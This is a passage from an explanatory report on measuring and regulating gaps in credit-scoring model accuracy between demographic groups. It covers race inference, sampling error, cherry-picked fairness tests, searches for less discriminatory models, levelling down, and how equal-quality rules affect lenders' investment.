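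The analyst then has to use these probabilities to assign people to groups. One method is to set a threshold and treat everyone above it as Black. Another is to weight each person by the probabilities, so that this applicant counts as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one. The threshold method tends to exaggerate gaps between groups and the weighted method tends to understate them, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018).

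In their simplest example, a protected group and a reference group have 100 applicants each. A high-income neighbourhood contains 70 of the reference group and 30 of the protected group, and a low-income neighbourhood contains the other 30 and 70. The lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the low-income one, so the true approval rates are 70% for the reference group and 30% for the protected group, a gap of 40 points. With a threshold of 50%, the analyst assigns everyone in the high-income neighbourhood to the reference group and everyone in the low-income one to the protected group, and measures a gap of 100 points. The weighted method gives exactly 40 points, because people in the same neighbourhood have the same chance of approval regardless of race.

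That stops being true if race is also related to approval within a neighbourhood. Suppose the lender approves 100% of the reference group and 80% of the protected group in the richer neighbourhood, and 40% and 20% in the poorer one. The true gap is now 44 points, but the threshold method gives 68 and the weighted method gives 27.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in public mortgage data, where they could check their estimates against recorded race. The size of the error also varied a lot with the threshold. In small-business lending, the weighted method seems to hide much of the gap. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) cites a study of applications to the online marketplace Lendio from 2017 to 2019, in which the approval gap was 1.4 points using BISG and 2.3 points using race inferred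 from images. The bias can go in either direction, though the critics of the Ally case may have been right about some uses of BISG.

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that an analyst generally can't determine the exact size of a disparity from such indirect information without adding an assumption. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) assumes that a surname is related to the outcome only through race, after accounting for location and other recorded facts. Fisher and colleagues make a similar assumption and fit a line relating approval rates to the probability of being Black. If lenders approve 72% of people with a 20% probability of being Black and 60% of those with an 80% probability, extending the line to 0% and 100% gives approval rates of 76% and 56%, a gap of 20 points.

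Fisher and colleagues tested this on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles. They used surnames without addresses because where people live can affect approval in other ways. Combining surnames with better estimates of the racial mix at each income level cut the typical error in the Black–white adverse impact ratio from 10.6 points to 2.2. The test was partly simulated, and the researchers work for Stratyfy, a software company with an interest in the subject. The method would fail if lenders discriminated by name.

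These studies all measured approval gaps, but mislabelling would also shrink a measured gap in model quality. If two groups have the same number of repayers and true positive rates of 90% and 80%, and an analyst puts a random 20% of each group's repayers in the other group, the measured rates will be 88% and 82%, a gap of 6 points instead of 10. Blattner and Nelson also inferred race from names and addresses, so they may have understated the accuracy gap between minority and other mortgage applicants.

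### How small a gap could a regulator detect?

Suppose a regulator knows every applicant's race and how everyone would have repaid. It still has only a sample of applicants, so a measured gap will differ from the true one by chance. The 95% margin of error on a gap between two true positive rates is

1.96 × √( r₁ × (1 − r₁) / n₁ + r₂ × (1 − r₂) / n₂ )

where r₁ and r₂ are the rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of repayers in each group. With 500 repayers in the protected group, 5,000 in the reference group and rates near 85%, the margin is about 3.3 points. The smaller group accounts for most of it. Doubling the reference group to 10,000 would only reduce the margin to 3.2 points, but doubling the protected group to 1,000 would reduce it to 2.4.

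A lender of this size could detect a gap of about 6 points, like the one the Philadelphia Fed researchers estimated for poorer neighbourhoods. A lender with only 100 repayers in the protected group would have a margin of error of 7.1 points and could easily miss that gap. To measure a gap to within one point, a lender would need about 9,800 repayers in each group. Few lenders have that many Native American borrowers, for example.

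This makes it hard to set a pass mark. If a regulator acted only on statistically significant gaps, small lenders would rarely fail, however bad their models were. If it failed every lender with a measured gap above 2 points, a lender with 500 repayers in one group and 5,000 in the other would fail about 12% of the time by chance, even if its model were equally good for both. A regulator could pool data from several years, or from several lenders that use the same vendor's score, but models and economic conditions change over time.

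Small samples also affect the model itself. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study a developer who chooses a balance between overall accuracy and equal errors across groups, then estimates the model from limited data. The limited data can make predictions worse for one group and better for the other, even if it does little harm to overall accuracy. A lender can therefore aim for equal quality and follow a sound procedure but still end up with an unintended gap.

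### Picking the test that flatters the model

A lender that tests its own model chooses the metric, the cut-off, the method for inferring race, the way to fill in refused applicants' outcomes, and the sample. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, warn that lenders may try many models and report one that looks fair only on the data they used. They named the practice after p-hacking, in which researchers rerun an analysis until they get a statistically significant result. A lender can do this deliberately, or innocently by picking the best-looking of several models.

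They trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software designed to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women. They repeated this ten times, each time splitting the data differently into training and test sets. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20 points, compared with 9 to 11 points for the others. But on its best split its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A lender that reported only that split could have presented the worst model as the fairest. On a set of German credit data, the average gap for logistic regression was 9.2 points and its smallest was 0.8 points.

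Their experiments concerned approval rates, but the same trick would work on error rates. Suppose a model has a true gap of 6 points between two groups, and a lender tests it on ten separate samples, each with 500 repayers from one group and 5,000 from the other. If the lender reports only the smallest gap, that figure will average about 3.4 points.

A test done honestly can also stop being accurate when the applicants change. Black and colleagues trained and tested models in one part of Boston and then tried them in another. The approval gap rose from 8.7 points to 30.6 for the logistic regression and from 1.0 to 5.9 for the random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. A lender that expands into a new city, or buys a model that a vendor tested elsewhere, could run into the same problem.

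Black and colleagues want developers to register their fairness tests in advance, document every analysis they run, and give users a way to test a model on their own applicants. They point out that courts have long expected people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity isn't due to chance, and argue that a company claiming its model is fair should meet a similar standard. These safeguards would help most with honest lenders, because a regulator would still find it hard to detect tests that a lender ran but didn't record.

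Caro and Nelson's stress test, adapted from work by Talia Gillis and Jann Spiess, would let the regulator, rather than the lender, choose the data. The regulator would run every lender's model on the same set of applicants, much as bank supervisors test how banks would cope with a hypothetical recession. If the set came from lotteries that gave loans at random to people whose race was recorded, the regulator would know both how the loans turned out and which group each borrower belonged to. But it would have to keep the data secret, or lenders would build models to suit it, and replace the data as the economy changed. The test would also show only how a model treats the people in the set, who may differ a good deal from the lender's own applicants.

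## What can a lender do to make its model equally good?

A lender whose model predicts worse for one group can close the gap in several ways, but only some of them help that group. For example, a lender might approve 720 repayers and 40 defaulters out of 1,000 applicants in group A, but 640 repayers and 120 defaulters in group B. The table shows the results of five responses, with profit measured by the number of repaid loans that would earn it. The calculations use the Philadelphia Fed researchers' assumption that one default cancels the profit on four repaid loans.

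| Response | Group A: repayers / defaulters approved | Group B: repayers / defaulters approved | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 720 / 40 | 640 / 120 | 10 points | 40 points | 720 |
| Better data on group B | 720 / 40 | 720 / 40 | 0 | 0 | 1,120 |
| Another model with the same total errors | 680 / 80 | 680 / 80 | 0 | 0 | 720 |
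| Lower cut-off for group B | 720 / 40 | 720 / 160 | 0 | 60 points | 640 |
| Worse predictions for group A | 640 / 120 | 640 / 120 | 0 | 0 | 320 |
| Turning away thin files in group B | 720 / 40 | 180 / 10 | 0 | 0 | 700 |

Four of the five responses remove both gaps. A regulator who looked only at the gaps couldn't distinguish a lender that found 80 more good borrowers in group B from one that refused 80 more good borrowers in group A.

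### Collect better data on the group

A lender can collect more information about applicants whose records are least informative. It might ask applicants with thin files for access to their bank accounts, or buy data on rent payments. If this made its predictions for group B as good as those for group A, 80 more repayers in group B would get loans and 80 defaulters would no longer get them. The lender's gain would equal the profit on 400 good loans. No one else would lose a loan, and some of the defaulters would be better off without one.

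Real gains are likely to be much smaller, since bank data narrowed the accuracy gap only slightly in Zhao and Cochran's tests. A lender can also get some information only by taking the risk of lending. A lottery among the people it refuses in group B, like the one described earlier, would cost it the profit on 65 good loans for every 100 people approved, or $13,000 if a good loan earns $200. It would need to approve far more than 100 people to train a better model.

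The law allows all this as long as the lender doesn't use race to decide whom to ask. The lender can ask everyone for bank records, or everyone with fewer than three credit accounts, but asking only Black applicants would be disparate treatment. Applicants also lose some privacy because they have to show the lender what they earn and spend, and people without bank accounts don't benefit.

### Search for a less discriminatory model

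A lender can also keep the same data and look for a different model. Developers choose which variables to include, how complicated to make the model, and what random number to start the training from. Different choices often produce models that perform about equally well overall but make different predictions for particular applicants, which researchers call model multiplicity. If the predictions differ for enough people in group B, one of these models may have a smaller gap in quality between the groups than the model the lender uses now.

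A typical search goes like this:

1. The developer measures the current model's accuracy and the gap between groups, using applicants left out of the training data.
2. The developer builds many alternatives by changing the variables, settings or random starting point, or by using software that penalises gaps during training.
3. The developer discards every alternative that loses more than a tolerated amount of accuracy. Participants in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) described building thousands of candidates and tolerating a loss of 1–2%.
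4. The developer picks the remaining model with the smallest gap, and checks it on fresh applicants.

Most searches cover only one type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending to argue for comparing different types as well.

Developers usually try to shrink the gap in approval rates, but they can do the same for error rates. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, wrote software that looks for the best linear model, meaning one that adds up weighted variables. It solves this problem:

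minimise the largest gap in FNR between groups, subject to

FNR(new) ≤ FNR(old) + ε₁ and FPR(new) ≤ FPR(old) + ε₂

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of repayers whom the lender refuses, so a gap in FNR is the same size as the gap in true positive rates. The two ε terms are how much accuracy the lender will give up, and they can be zero. The software limits both error rates because a model that makes as many mistakes as the old one could still cost the lender far more if it approves defaulters where the old model refused repayers.

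Most fairness software approximates the error counts because the approximations are easier to optimise. The software by Gillis and colleagues uses the exact counts, which takes more computing but sometimes makes it possible to prove that no linear model does better. In 14 of their 18 tests, it took less than an hour to find a model and prove it was the best linear one. A lender could show such a proof to a regulator, but the proof would only cover linear models that use the same variables and applicants. A different type of model, or one built with new data, might still do better.

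The tests covered three public datasets: applicants for home-equity credit lines, German borrowers, and US census records used to predict income. The groups were people with and without thin files in the first dataset, and men and women in the other two. The software narrowed the gap in all 18 tests on the data it searched, and in 15 of them on fresh data. In one test on the home-equity applicants, the gap fell from 10.2 points to 2.3 on fresh data. The new model made slightly more errors, refusing 52.1% of repayers, up from 51.2%, and approving 12.6% of defaulters, up from 11.6%.

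But the count of 15 successes is based only on the gap. The German dataset has 1,000 borrowers, and the search used 200 of them. On those 200, the alternative to a logistic regression refused no repayers. On 200 fresh borrowers it refused 21% of repayers and approved 62% of defaulters, compared with 42% and 34% for the original model. If the profit on three good loans covers the loss on one default, as Gillis and colleagues assume, the original model would have earned the profit on about 17 good loans from the fresh borrowers, and the alternative would have lost the profit on about 4. A lender with few applicants could easily adopt a model that looks fairer in the search but performs worse on new borrowers.

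The limits on error rates also apply to all applicants together, so the lender can meet them by moving errors from one group to another. In the table's third row, the new model approves 680 repayers and 80 defaulters in each group. Total errors and profit stay the same, but forty more repayers in group B get loans and forty fewer in group A do.

### How far can a search go?

A challenger in a lawsuit can nearly always find a model that looks better than the lender's on past data. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives an extreme example, in which the challenger knows who repaid in the lender's training data and who applied after the lender put the model into use. The challenger could then write a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the training data, and the same share of each group among the later applicants. This rule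 would have perfect accuracy on the training data and equal approval rates among the later applicants, but it would be useless for new applicants. A flexible model can also memorise data to a lesser degree, and by the time a case reaches court there may be no unseen data left to test for this. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court should ask whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to work as well on future applicants. One warning sign would be an alternative much more complex than the lender's model.

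A lender might answer that it can't equalise approvals without losing accuracy. Laufer and colleagues work out when that is true. They score a model by its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the weight given to approving defaulters. Suppose group 1 repays more often than group 2. A model with equal approval rates can match the lender's model if the lender's score is no higher than

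1 − min(n₁ / n₊, λ × n₂ / n₋) × (p₁ − p₂)

n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the total numbers of repayers and defaulters, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that would repay. In group A, 800 out of 1,000 people would repay, and in group C, 600 out of 1,000 would. With λ set to 1, the limit is 1 − (1,000 / 1,400) × 0.2, or 0.86. The lender's model scores 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. Because this is below the limit, the lender could in principle approve both groups at the same rate with no loss.

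This isn't much help in practice, because the calculation allows for models that predict exactly who will repay. It shows that equal approvals are mathematically possible at the lender's level of accuracy, but nobody may be able to build a model that achieves them.

Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the single least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means nobody has a fast method that works in every case. A lender might therefore also say that the search is too hard. But the same paper proves that a lender with full information about its applicants could quickly get as close to the best model as it likes. If courts required a challenger's model to be noticeably better than the lender's, a lender that searched well would have little to fear.

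Finally, they tested a simple search. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model, mostly on random resamples of the same data. They then drew 100 at a time, picked the one with the smallest approval gap on one set of people, and tested it on another. On census data, used to predict who earned more than $50,000, this cut the gap by 4.5 points for decision trees and 1.0 point for random forests. The random forests also became slightly more accurate. On the much smaller German credit dataset, the search made no significant difference.

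The version they picked often wasn't the fairest of the 100 on fresh data. It was the fairest in 73% of searches with decision trees on the census data and 37% with resampled random forests, but in fewer than 2% on the German data. A lender that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that turns out to be fairer. Laufer and colleagues conclude that punishing lenders for this, as some legal scholars have proposed, may be a mistake.

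The law doesn't forbid lenders from searching for a less discriminatory model, but they are under less pressure to do so than before. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that firms should have to make a reasonable search. Since then, the CFPB has dropped the effects test. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which also polices some lenders, has stopped enforcing disparate impact. Mortgage lenders and lenders in states such as New Jersey still have a legal reason to search. Choosing a model because of its effect on one race carries some legal risk even if the model doesn't use race, though *Ricci* leaves employers room to consider fairness while designing a test.

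### Set a separate cut-off for the group

A lender can leave the model unchanged and approve people in the badly predicted group at lower scores. Meursault and colleagues (2025) tested this for low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods. They used a random 1% of the people in a 5% sample of Americans with credit records, with data from 2000 to 2021, and excluded anyone already 90 days behind on a debt. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model to predict who would fall 90 days behind on any account over the next two years. They trained each model on two years of data, used it to make predictions for a later two years, and repeated this eight times.

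They then imagined a lender that sets one cut-off for everyone to maximise profit on the four-to-one assumption. Under the XGBoost model, this lender approved 91% of repayers in better-off neighbourhoods and 85% in poorer ones. To close the gap, they lowered the cut-off for poorer neighbourhoods until the lender approved about 91% of repayers there too. An earlier version of this method, by Moritz Hardt and co-authors, would also have raised the cut-off slightly for better-off neighbourhoods. Meursault and colleagues kept that cut-off unchanged so that no group's approval rate would fall.

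Closing the gap cost the lender about 0.6% of its profit, while replacing the logistic regression with XGBoost raised profit by about 1%. A lender that did both would cut the gap from 7 points to zero and still raise its profit by about half a per cent. Meursault and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators tie separate cut-offs to the adoption of better models.

The cost to the lender is uncertain, because some of the study's results don't fit together. The study reports that in poorer neighbourhoods, the share of people who were approved and repaid rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, while the share who were approved and defaulted rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. That is 96 more good loans and 18 more bad ones per 1,000 people. If one default cancels the profit from four good loans, the lender would gain. The study also assumes that people would repay a new loan as they repay their existing debts, and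 it pools customers from many lenders, so a single lender could see quite different results.

Lower cut-offs don't improve the model. In the example, the model only passes or fails applicants, so the lender would have to approve a random half of the group B applicants it now refuses. This would add 80 repayers and 40 defaulters. The true positive rates would then match at 90%, but group B's false positive rate would rise from 60% to 80%, against 20% for group A. That would satisfy a rule that covers only true positive rates, but not one that requires equalised odds. The 80 extra repayers would benefit, but some of the 40 extra defaulters would end up with damaged credit and be pursued by debt collectors.

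Setting separate cut-offs by race or sex is disparate treatment. Meursault and colleagues leave open whether a lender could set cut-offs by neighbourhood income, which is correlated with race but isn't a protected trait under the law. The CFPB's new rule probably makes this easier for a lender that wants to serve poorer areas, as the Community Reinvestment Act encourages banks to do. The rule would not protect a lender that chose the neighbourhoods as a stand-in for race.

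They suggested special purpose credit programmes as a possible legal route, but for-profit lenders can no longer define the group such a programme serves by race or sex. In August 2026, seven federal agencies also withdrew their 2022 guidance encouraging these programmes (Volkova 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

### Make the better predictions worse

A lender can also match group A's error rates to group B's without doing anything for group B. It runs its model as usual, then approves at random 29 in 35 of the group A applicants the model accepts, and 19 in 35 of those it rejects. The results are:

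- repayers approved: 720 × 29/35 + 80 × 19/35 = 640
- defaulters approved: 40 × 29/35 + 160 × 19/35 = 120

Group A now has the same results as group B, so the lender meets equalised odds, and the adverse impact ratio is still 1. About 123 repayers in group A who used to get loans no longer do, and about 43 others get one by chance. The lender's profit from group A falls from the equivalent of 560 good loans to 160.

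Nobody in group B gains from levelling down, and some may lose. If the lender charges everyone the same interest rate, as in the earlier pricing example, the rate rises from 20.7% to 28.3% for both groups, because only 1,280 of the 1,520 borrowers now repay.

No lender would do exactly this. ECOA protects group A's applicants as well as group B's, so refusing them at random because of their race is disparate treatment. When approvals are random, people can also apply again, as Gillis and colleagues point out. A group A applicant with a 19 in 35 chance each time would have a 90% chance of at least one approval in three tries.

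Milder versions are common in fairness software, however. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) explain why in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. A requirement of equal true positive rates doesn't set how high the rates should be, so 60% for both groups satisfies it as well as 90% for both. Software that looks for the most accurate model meeting the requirement will change borderline decisions, because changing those reduces accuracy least. It approves some borderline people in the worse-served group and refuses some in the better-served one. Raising the worse-served group to the other's level would mean reversing predictions further from the borderline, which would reduce accuracy more.

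Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from the guides to two popular toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both toolkits narrowed gaps partly by making results worse for the better-served group. In the IBM example, which used the German credit data, women gained and men lost. Developers may not notice, because fairness reports usually give the gap between groups rather than each group's results.

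#### Is it ever right to level down?

Philosophers have argued about levelling down for decades. Strict egalitarians think equality is good in itself, even when it benefits nobody. Derek Parfit discussed a government that can't house everyone and achieves equality by abolishing public housing. Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen described three people in a lifeboat that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. If only equality mattered, it would be better for all three to drown than for two to survive.

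Mittelstadt and colleagues reject levelling down in almost all uses of machine learning. It harms people in the better-served group without helping anyone. It also shows little respect for the worse-served group, since the developer responds to their complaint by hurting someone else, and it may stigmatise them and weaken solidarity between groups. They argue that equality law is meant to improve the position of disadvantaged people, and that levelling down wastes an opportunity to do so. The legal argument is less decisive than the rest, because treating two people equally badly satisfies a plain principle of equal treatment, so they have to rely on the broader aims of equality law to rule out levelling down.

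One argument for levelling down is that people in group B can reasonably object to getting worse decisions than people in group A, and levelling down removes that complaint. Someone who values both equality and welfare can agree that this is an improvement in one respect and still think it isn't worth losing 80 good loans. Levelling down might also help group B in a market where the groups compete for the same thing. If fewer people in group A can get mortgages, houses may become cheaper for buyers in group B, though that would depend on local housing supply and wouldn't apply to credit cards. Even if levelling down is bad, a rule requiring equality could help group B, because the lender in the example would lose so much profit by levelling down that it might prefer to improve its data.

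Mittelstadt and colleagues would rather set a minimum standard for every group. Suppose a regulator required a true positive rate of at least 85%. Making predictions worse for group A would not help the lender comply. But the lender could comply by approving a random quarter of the people it refuses in group B, which would add 40 repayers and 20 defaulters without improving the model. The regulator would therefore also need to set a maximum false positive rate. If the maximum were 40%, the lender would have to predict better for group B or stop serving some of its applicants.

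### Stop serving the group, or leave the product

A lender can't refuse everyone in a protected group, but it can discourage or exclude the people it finds hardest to assess. Suppose 250 of group B's 1,000 applicants have long credit records, and the model works as well for them as for group A. It approves 180 of the 200 who would repay and 10 of the 50 who would default. The other 750 have thin credit files, and the model does little better than chance for them, approving 460 of the 600 who would repay and 110 of the 150 who would default.

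If the lender stopped taking applications from people with thin files, group B's measured error rates would match group A's exactly. The lender would lose the profit on only 20 good loans, because the defaults among thin-file borrowers already cancel nearly all the profit on them. The 460 repayers would lose their loans, and the lender's figures would no longer include them. (The example assumes that group A has no thin files. If it had some, they would lose out too.)

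Lenders can also avoid these applicants without refusing them, for example by advertising elsewhere or closing branches. The CFPB's new rule no longer treats either as discouragement. As the CFPB now reads ECOA, a lender may also require a minimum number of credit accounts, unless it does so to exclude a protected group, though a mortgage lender could still face a disparate impact claim. To stop lenders from avoiding these applicants, a regulator would have to look at who applies as well as how accurately the lender judges them.

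A lender can lawfully stop offering a product, which removes every gap in model quality between groups for that product. This makes most sense when the product earns little and carries high legal risk. Place (2026), in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*, reports that some banks had dismantled their special purpose credit programmes before federal agencies acted against them. Those banks were avoiding a different legal risk, but their example suggests that lenders may withdraw before a rule requires them to. Borrowers then have to go to another lender, which may charge more or have a model that predicts no better.

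### Keep an older, simpler model

A lender worried about how a new model will affect protected groups can decide not to adopt it. This saves money on computing and staff, and makes it easier to explain loan refusals to applicants and regulators. It is lawful, since no rule requires a lender to use the most accurate model available.

It may do little for equality, though. In the Philadelphia Fed study, the gap in true positive rates was about 7 points for the older logistic regression and 6 for XGBoost. In Gillis and colleagues' home-equity data, the gap between people with and without thin files was 10.2 points for logistic regression and 4.1 for a random forest. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the random forest refused many more repayers in both groups, which left less room for a gap.

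A lender might choose a different model if the regulator looks at approvals. In Laufer and colleagues' tests, the random forest was the most accurate model but had the largest gap in approval rates between groups. A lender that expected to be judged on approvals would have a reason to keep a simpler model. If the law also counted error rates, as Caro and Nelson propose, someone challenging the lender could present the random forest as the less discriminatory alternative, and the lender would have to justify keeping the simpler model.

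## Would an equal-quality rule make lenders invest more in their models, or less?

Under an equal-quality rule, a lender whose model predicted badly for one group would lose money. It could avoid the loss by improving those predictions, but could also spend less on its model or drop the group. Researchers who have modelled this choice reach opposite conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about the cost of better predictions.

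### The case that lenders would invest more

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argue that equalised odds moves the losses caused by bad predictions from borrowers, who can't improve the lender's model, to the lender, which can. Without a rule, a lender that can't pick out the good borrowers in a small group refuses many of them and loses little.

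For each group, a lender's scores allow only certain combinations of true and false positive rates. Equalised odds requires the same combination in every group, so the lender can use only those it can reach in all of them. In practice, it can do no better in any group than in the one it predicts worst. Any improvement in its predictions for that group raises its profit on all the others.

Without a rule, better data on group B raises the lender's profit in the earlier example from the equivalent of 720 good loans to 1,120, a gain of 400. Under equalised odds, the lender earns only 320 until it improves its predictions, so the same data raises its profit by 800.

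The difference is much larger for a small group. Suppose group B has 100 applicants for every 1,000 in group A. Better predictions for group B would then be worth 40 good loans without a rule. With a rule, they would raise profit from 176 to 616, a gain of 440.

That large gain depends on the lender continuing to serve group B. If it could stop serving group B, it would earn 560 from group A alone, so better predictions for group B would earn it 56 more than dropping the group. The rule would still strengthen the incentive to improve those predictions, but only from 40 to 56.

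Hardt and his co-authors tested the cost of several rules on 301,536 credit scores from 2003. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, and compared its profit with the most it could earn by setting a separate cut-off for each race:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
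| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

Equalised odds costs this lender about a fifth of its profit, which gives it a strong reason to look for better data. But Hardt and colleagues took the scores as given, so they calculated what a lender would lose from bad predictions without modelling how much it would spend to improve them.

### The case that lenders would invest less

In *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Fu, Aseri and colleagues let the lender choose how much to spend on its model. They compare equal treatment with a rule, often called "equal opportunity", that requires only equal true positive rates across groups.

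In the model, a lender chooses how much effort, s, to put into prediction, and each extra unit costs more than the last. Scores run from 0 to 1. Repayers' scores are spread evenly between γs and 1, and defaulters' scores between 0 and 1 − γs. With no effort, the two distributions are identical, and they overlap less as effort increases. γ measures how easy it is to predict repayment in a group, and it is higher for the reference group. The same s applies to both groups, so the lender can't improve predictions for the protected group alone.

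Suppose γ is 1 for the reference group and 0.5 for the protected group, and the lender chooses an effort of 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.6, the lender approves two-thirds of repayers and no defaulters in the reference group, and half of repayers and a quarter of defaulters in the protected group.

The lender lowers the protected group's cut-off to 0.47 to equalise the true positive rates. It now approves two-thirds of that group's repayers, but also 42% of its defaulters. If effort stayed at 0.4, these repayers would gain.

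But the lender lowers its effort below 0.4. A better model would let it approve more of the reference group's repayers, but the rule would then make it approve more people in the protected group, including defaulters. Fu and colleagues compare this to a tax on learning. With less effort, the lender's predictions get worse for both groups, and it becomes more cautious about whom it approves.

The protected group gains overall only if the benefit of the lower cut-off outweighs the harm from worse predictions, which depends on how risky the group is. Fu and colleagues assume that a lender would lose money if it approved everyone. The last two columns of the table use their cost formula and assume that the expected loss on the protected group's defaulters would exceed the expected profit on its repayers by 5% or 15%. In both cases, the lender would choose an effort of 0.4 under equal treatment.

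| | Equal treatment | Equal true positive rates, same effort | Equal true positive rates, 5% loss | Equal true positive rates, 15% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate, reference group | 67% | 67% | 57% | 43% |
| True positive rate, protected group | 50% | 67% | 57% | 43% |
| False positive rate, protected group | 25% | 42% | 35% | 25% |

When the loss is below about 10%, more of the protected group's repayers get loans than under equal treatment, and fewer of the reference group's do. When the loss is larger, both groups do worse.

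With the same numbers, equalised odds would be even worse. The lender would have to treat both groups as if its predictions for each were only as good as those for the protected group. No amount of effort would be worth its cost, so it would lend to nobody. Hardt and colleagues thought equalised odds would give lenders a much stronger incentive than equal true positive rates, but that depends on lenders being able to improve predictions specifically for the worst-served group.

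Fu and colleagues checked whether their result holds under other assumptions. In one version, approving more people now gives the lender better data later. In another, the rule encourages people in the protected group to become better borrowers. The lender's effort still falls in both.

The assumption that a better model widens the gap between groups needs checking most. Fu and colleagues tested several models on 3,776 loan applications from Prosper, an online lending platform. The best model was right about 73% of men and 65% of women. This supports the idea that some groups are harder to predict, but it doesn't show that more effort widens the gap.

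Other evidence suggests that an equal-quality rule may do little or nothing to discourage lenders from investing in better models. Machine learning slightly narrowed the gap in model quality between groups in both Blattner and Nelson's mortgage data and the Philadelphia Fed study. If better models narrow the gap a little, they also make the rule easier to meet.

### What if each group has its own costs?

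A lender can often spend money on one group in particular, for example by buying rent records for people with thin files. A made-up example shows how a rule might then work. Suppose the lender's profit from a group is

n × q − c × q² / 2

Here q is model quality, n is how much the lender earns from each unit of quality, and c is how quickly quality gets more expensive. Group A has n = 8 and c = 10, and group B has n = 2 and c = 5. Without a rule, the lender chooses q = n / c for each group, which gives 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. An equal-quality rule makes it choose a single q, and the best one is

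(8 + 2) / (10 + 5) = 0.67

| | Quality for A | Quality for B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's c is 5, no rule | 0.80 | 0.40 | 3.60 |
| B's c is 5, equal quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| B's c is 10, no rule | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.40 |
| B's c is 10, equal quality | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Serving A only | 0.80 | none | 3.20 |

When B's c is 5, the lender earns more by serving both groups equally well than by serving A alone, so it keeps B, whose predictions improve a lot. When B's c is 10, the lender earns more by dropping B, so people who used to get poor predictions now get no loans. The lender starts dropping B when B's c is about 5.6, so a fairly small error in estimating costs could lead a regulator to adopt a rule that harms B instead of helping it.

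Even when the rule works, the lender spends less on prediction in total. Its spending on B rises from 0.4 to 1.11, but its spending on A falls from 3.2 to 2.22. For any values of n and c in this example, the rule moves spending towards the worse-served group without raising the total, and part of the equality comes from worse predictions for the better-served group.

The minimum standard that Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer would do better here. If a regulator required a quality of at least 0.6 for everyone and B's c were 5, the lender would leave A at 0.8, raise B to 0.6 and earn 3.5. But a minimum can be too high. If B's c were 10, any minimum above 0.4 would make B unprofitable, and the lender would drop it.

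*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) uses almost the same cost structure to model a firm that sells doctors a diagnostic tool. The firm earns a fee each time a doctor uses the tool, and better accuracy costs more to achieve for disadvantaged patients. If a regulator requires equal accuracy, the firm chooses a level between the two it would have chosen freely. With two groups of equal size and plausible values, the rule might lower accuracy from 80% to 70% for the advantaged group and raise it from 65% to 70% for the disadvantaged group.

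Luan and colleagues also find that the rule can harm both groups of patients. Doctors in the model earn money by using the tool, so they sometimes use it when the benefit to the patient is too small to justify the cost. When the tool becomes more accurate for disadvantaged patients, doctors use it on more of them, including some who would be better off without it. If the firm's fee is in a middle range, the harm from this extra use outweighs the benefit of slightly better accuracy for disadvantaged patients, and advantaged patients are worse off because the tool is less accurate for them. If the fee is high enough, accuracy improves enough for disadvantaged patients to gain overall.

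This harm comes from the way doctors are paid, so it may not apply to lending. A bank that keeps its loans loses money when it approves people who default. A company that earns a fee for each loan and sells the loans to investors is a closer comparison, because it has a similar reason to approve too many people.

### Can a lender leave?

In the examples above, whether the rule helps often depends on whether the lender is free to drop group B. If the law could force the lender to keep lending to B, the group would gain even when its c was 10, because model quality for B would rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

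A lender would leave a market by turning away people with thin credit files or closing a product. How readily it would do so depends on the product. A large bank is unlikely to give up mortgages because of one group's error rates, but it might well give up small personal loans that already earned little.

Equal-quality rules are therefore most likely to raise model quality where the lender earns a lot from the whole market and can improve predictions for the worse-served group fairly cheaply. Zhao and Cochran's results give only moderate reason to hope that bank records would make those improvements cheap.

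### Charging for errors instead of requiring equality

A regulator could instead charge the lender for its errors in the worse-served group. Suppose the charge for group B, whose c is 5, is 0.5 × (1 − q). The lender raises B's quality from 0.4 to 0.5, leaves A's at 0.8, and still makes a small profit on B. If the charge doubles to 1 × (1 − q), the lender's best choice of quality for B would be 0.6, but it would lose money on B even at that quality, so it would drop the group. A subsidy for better predictions would raise quality without this risk, but someone would have to fund it.

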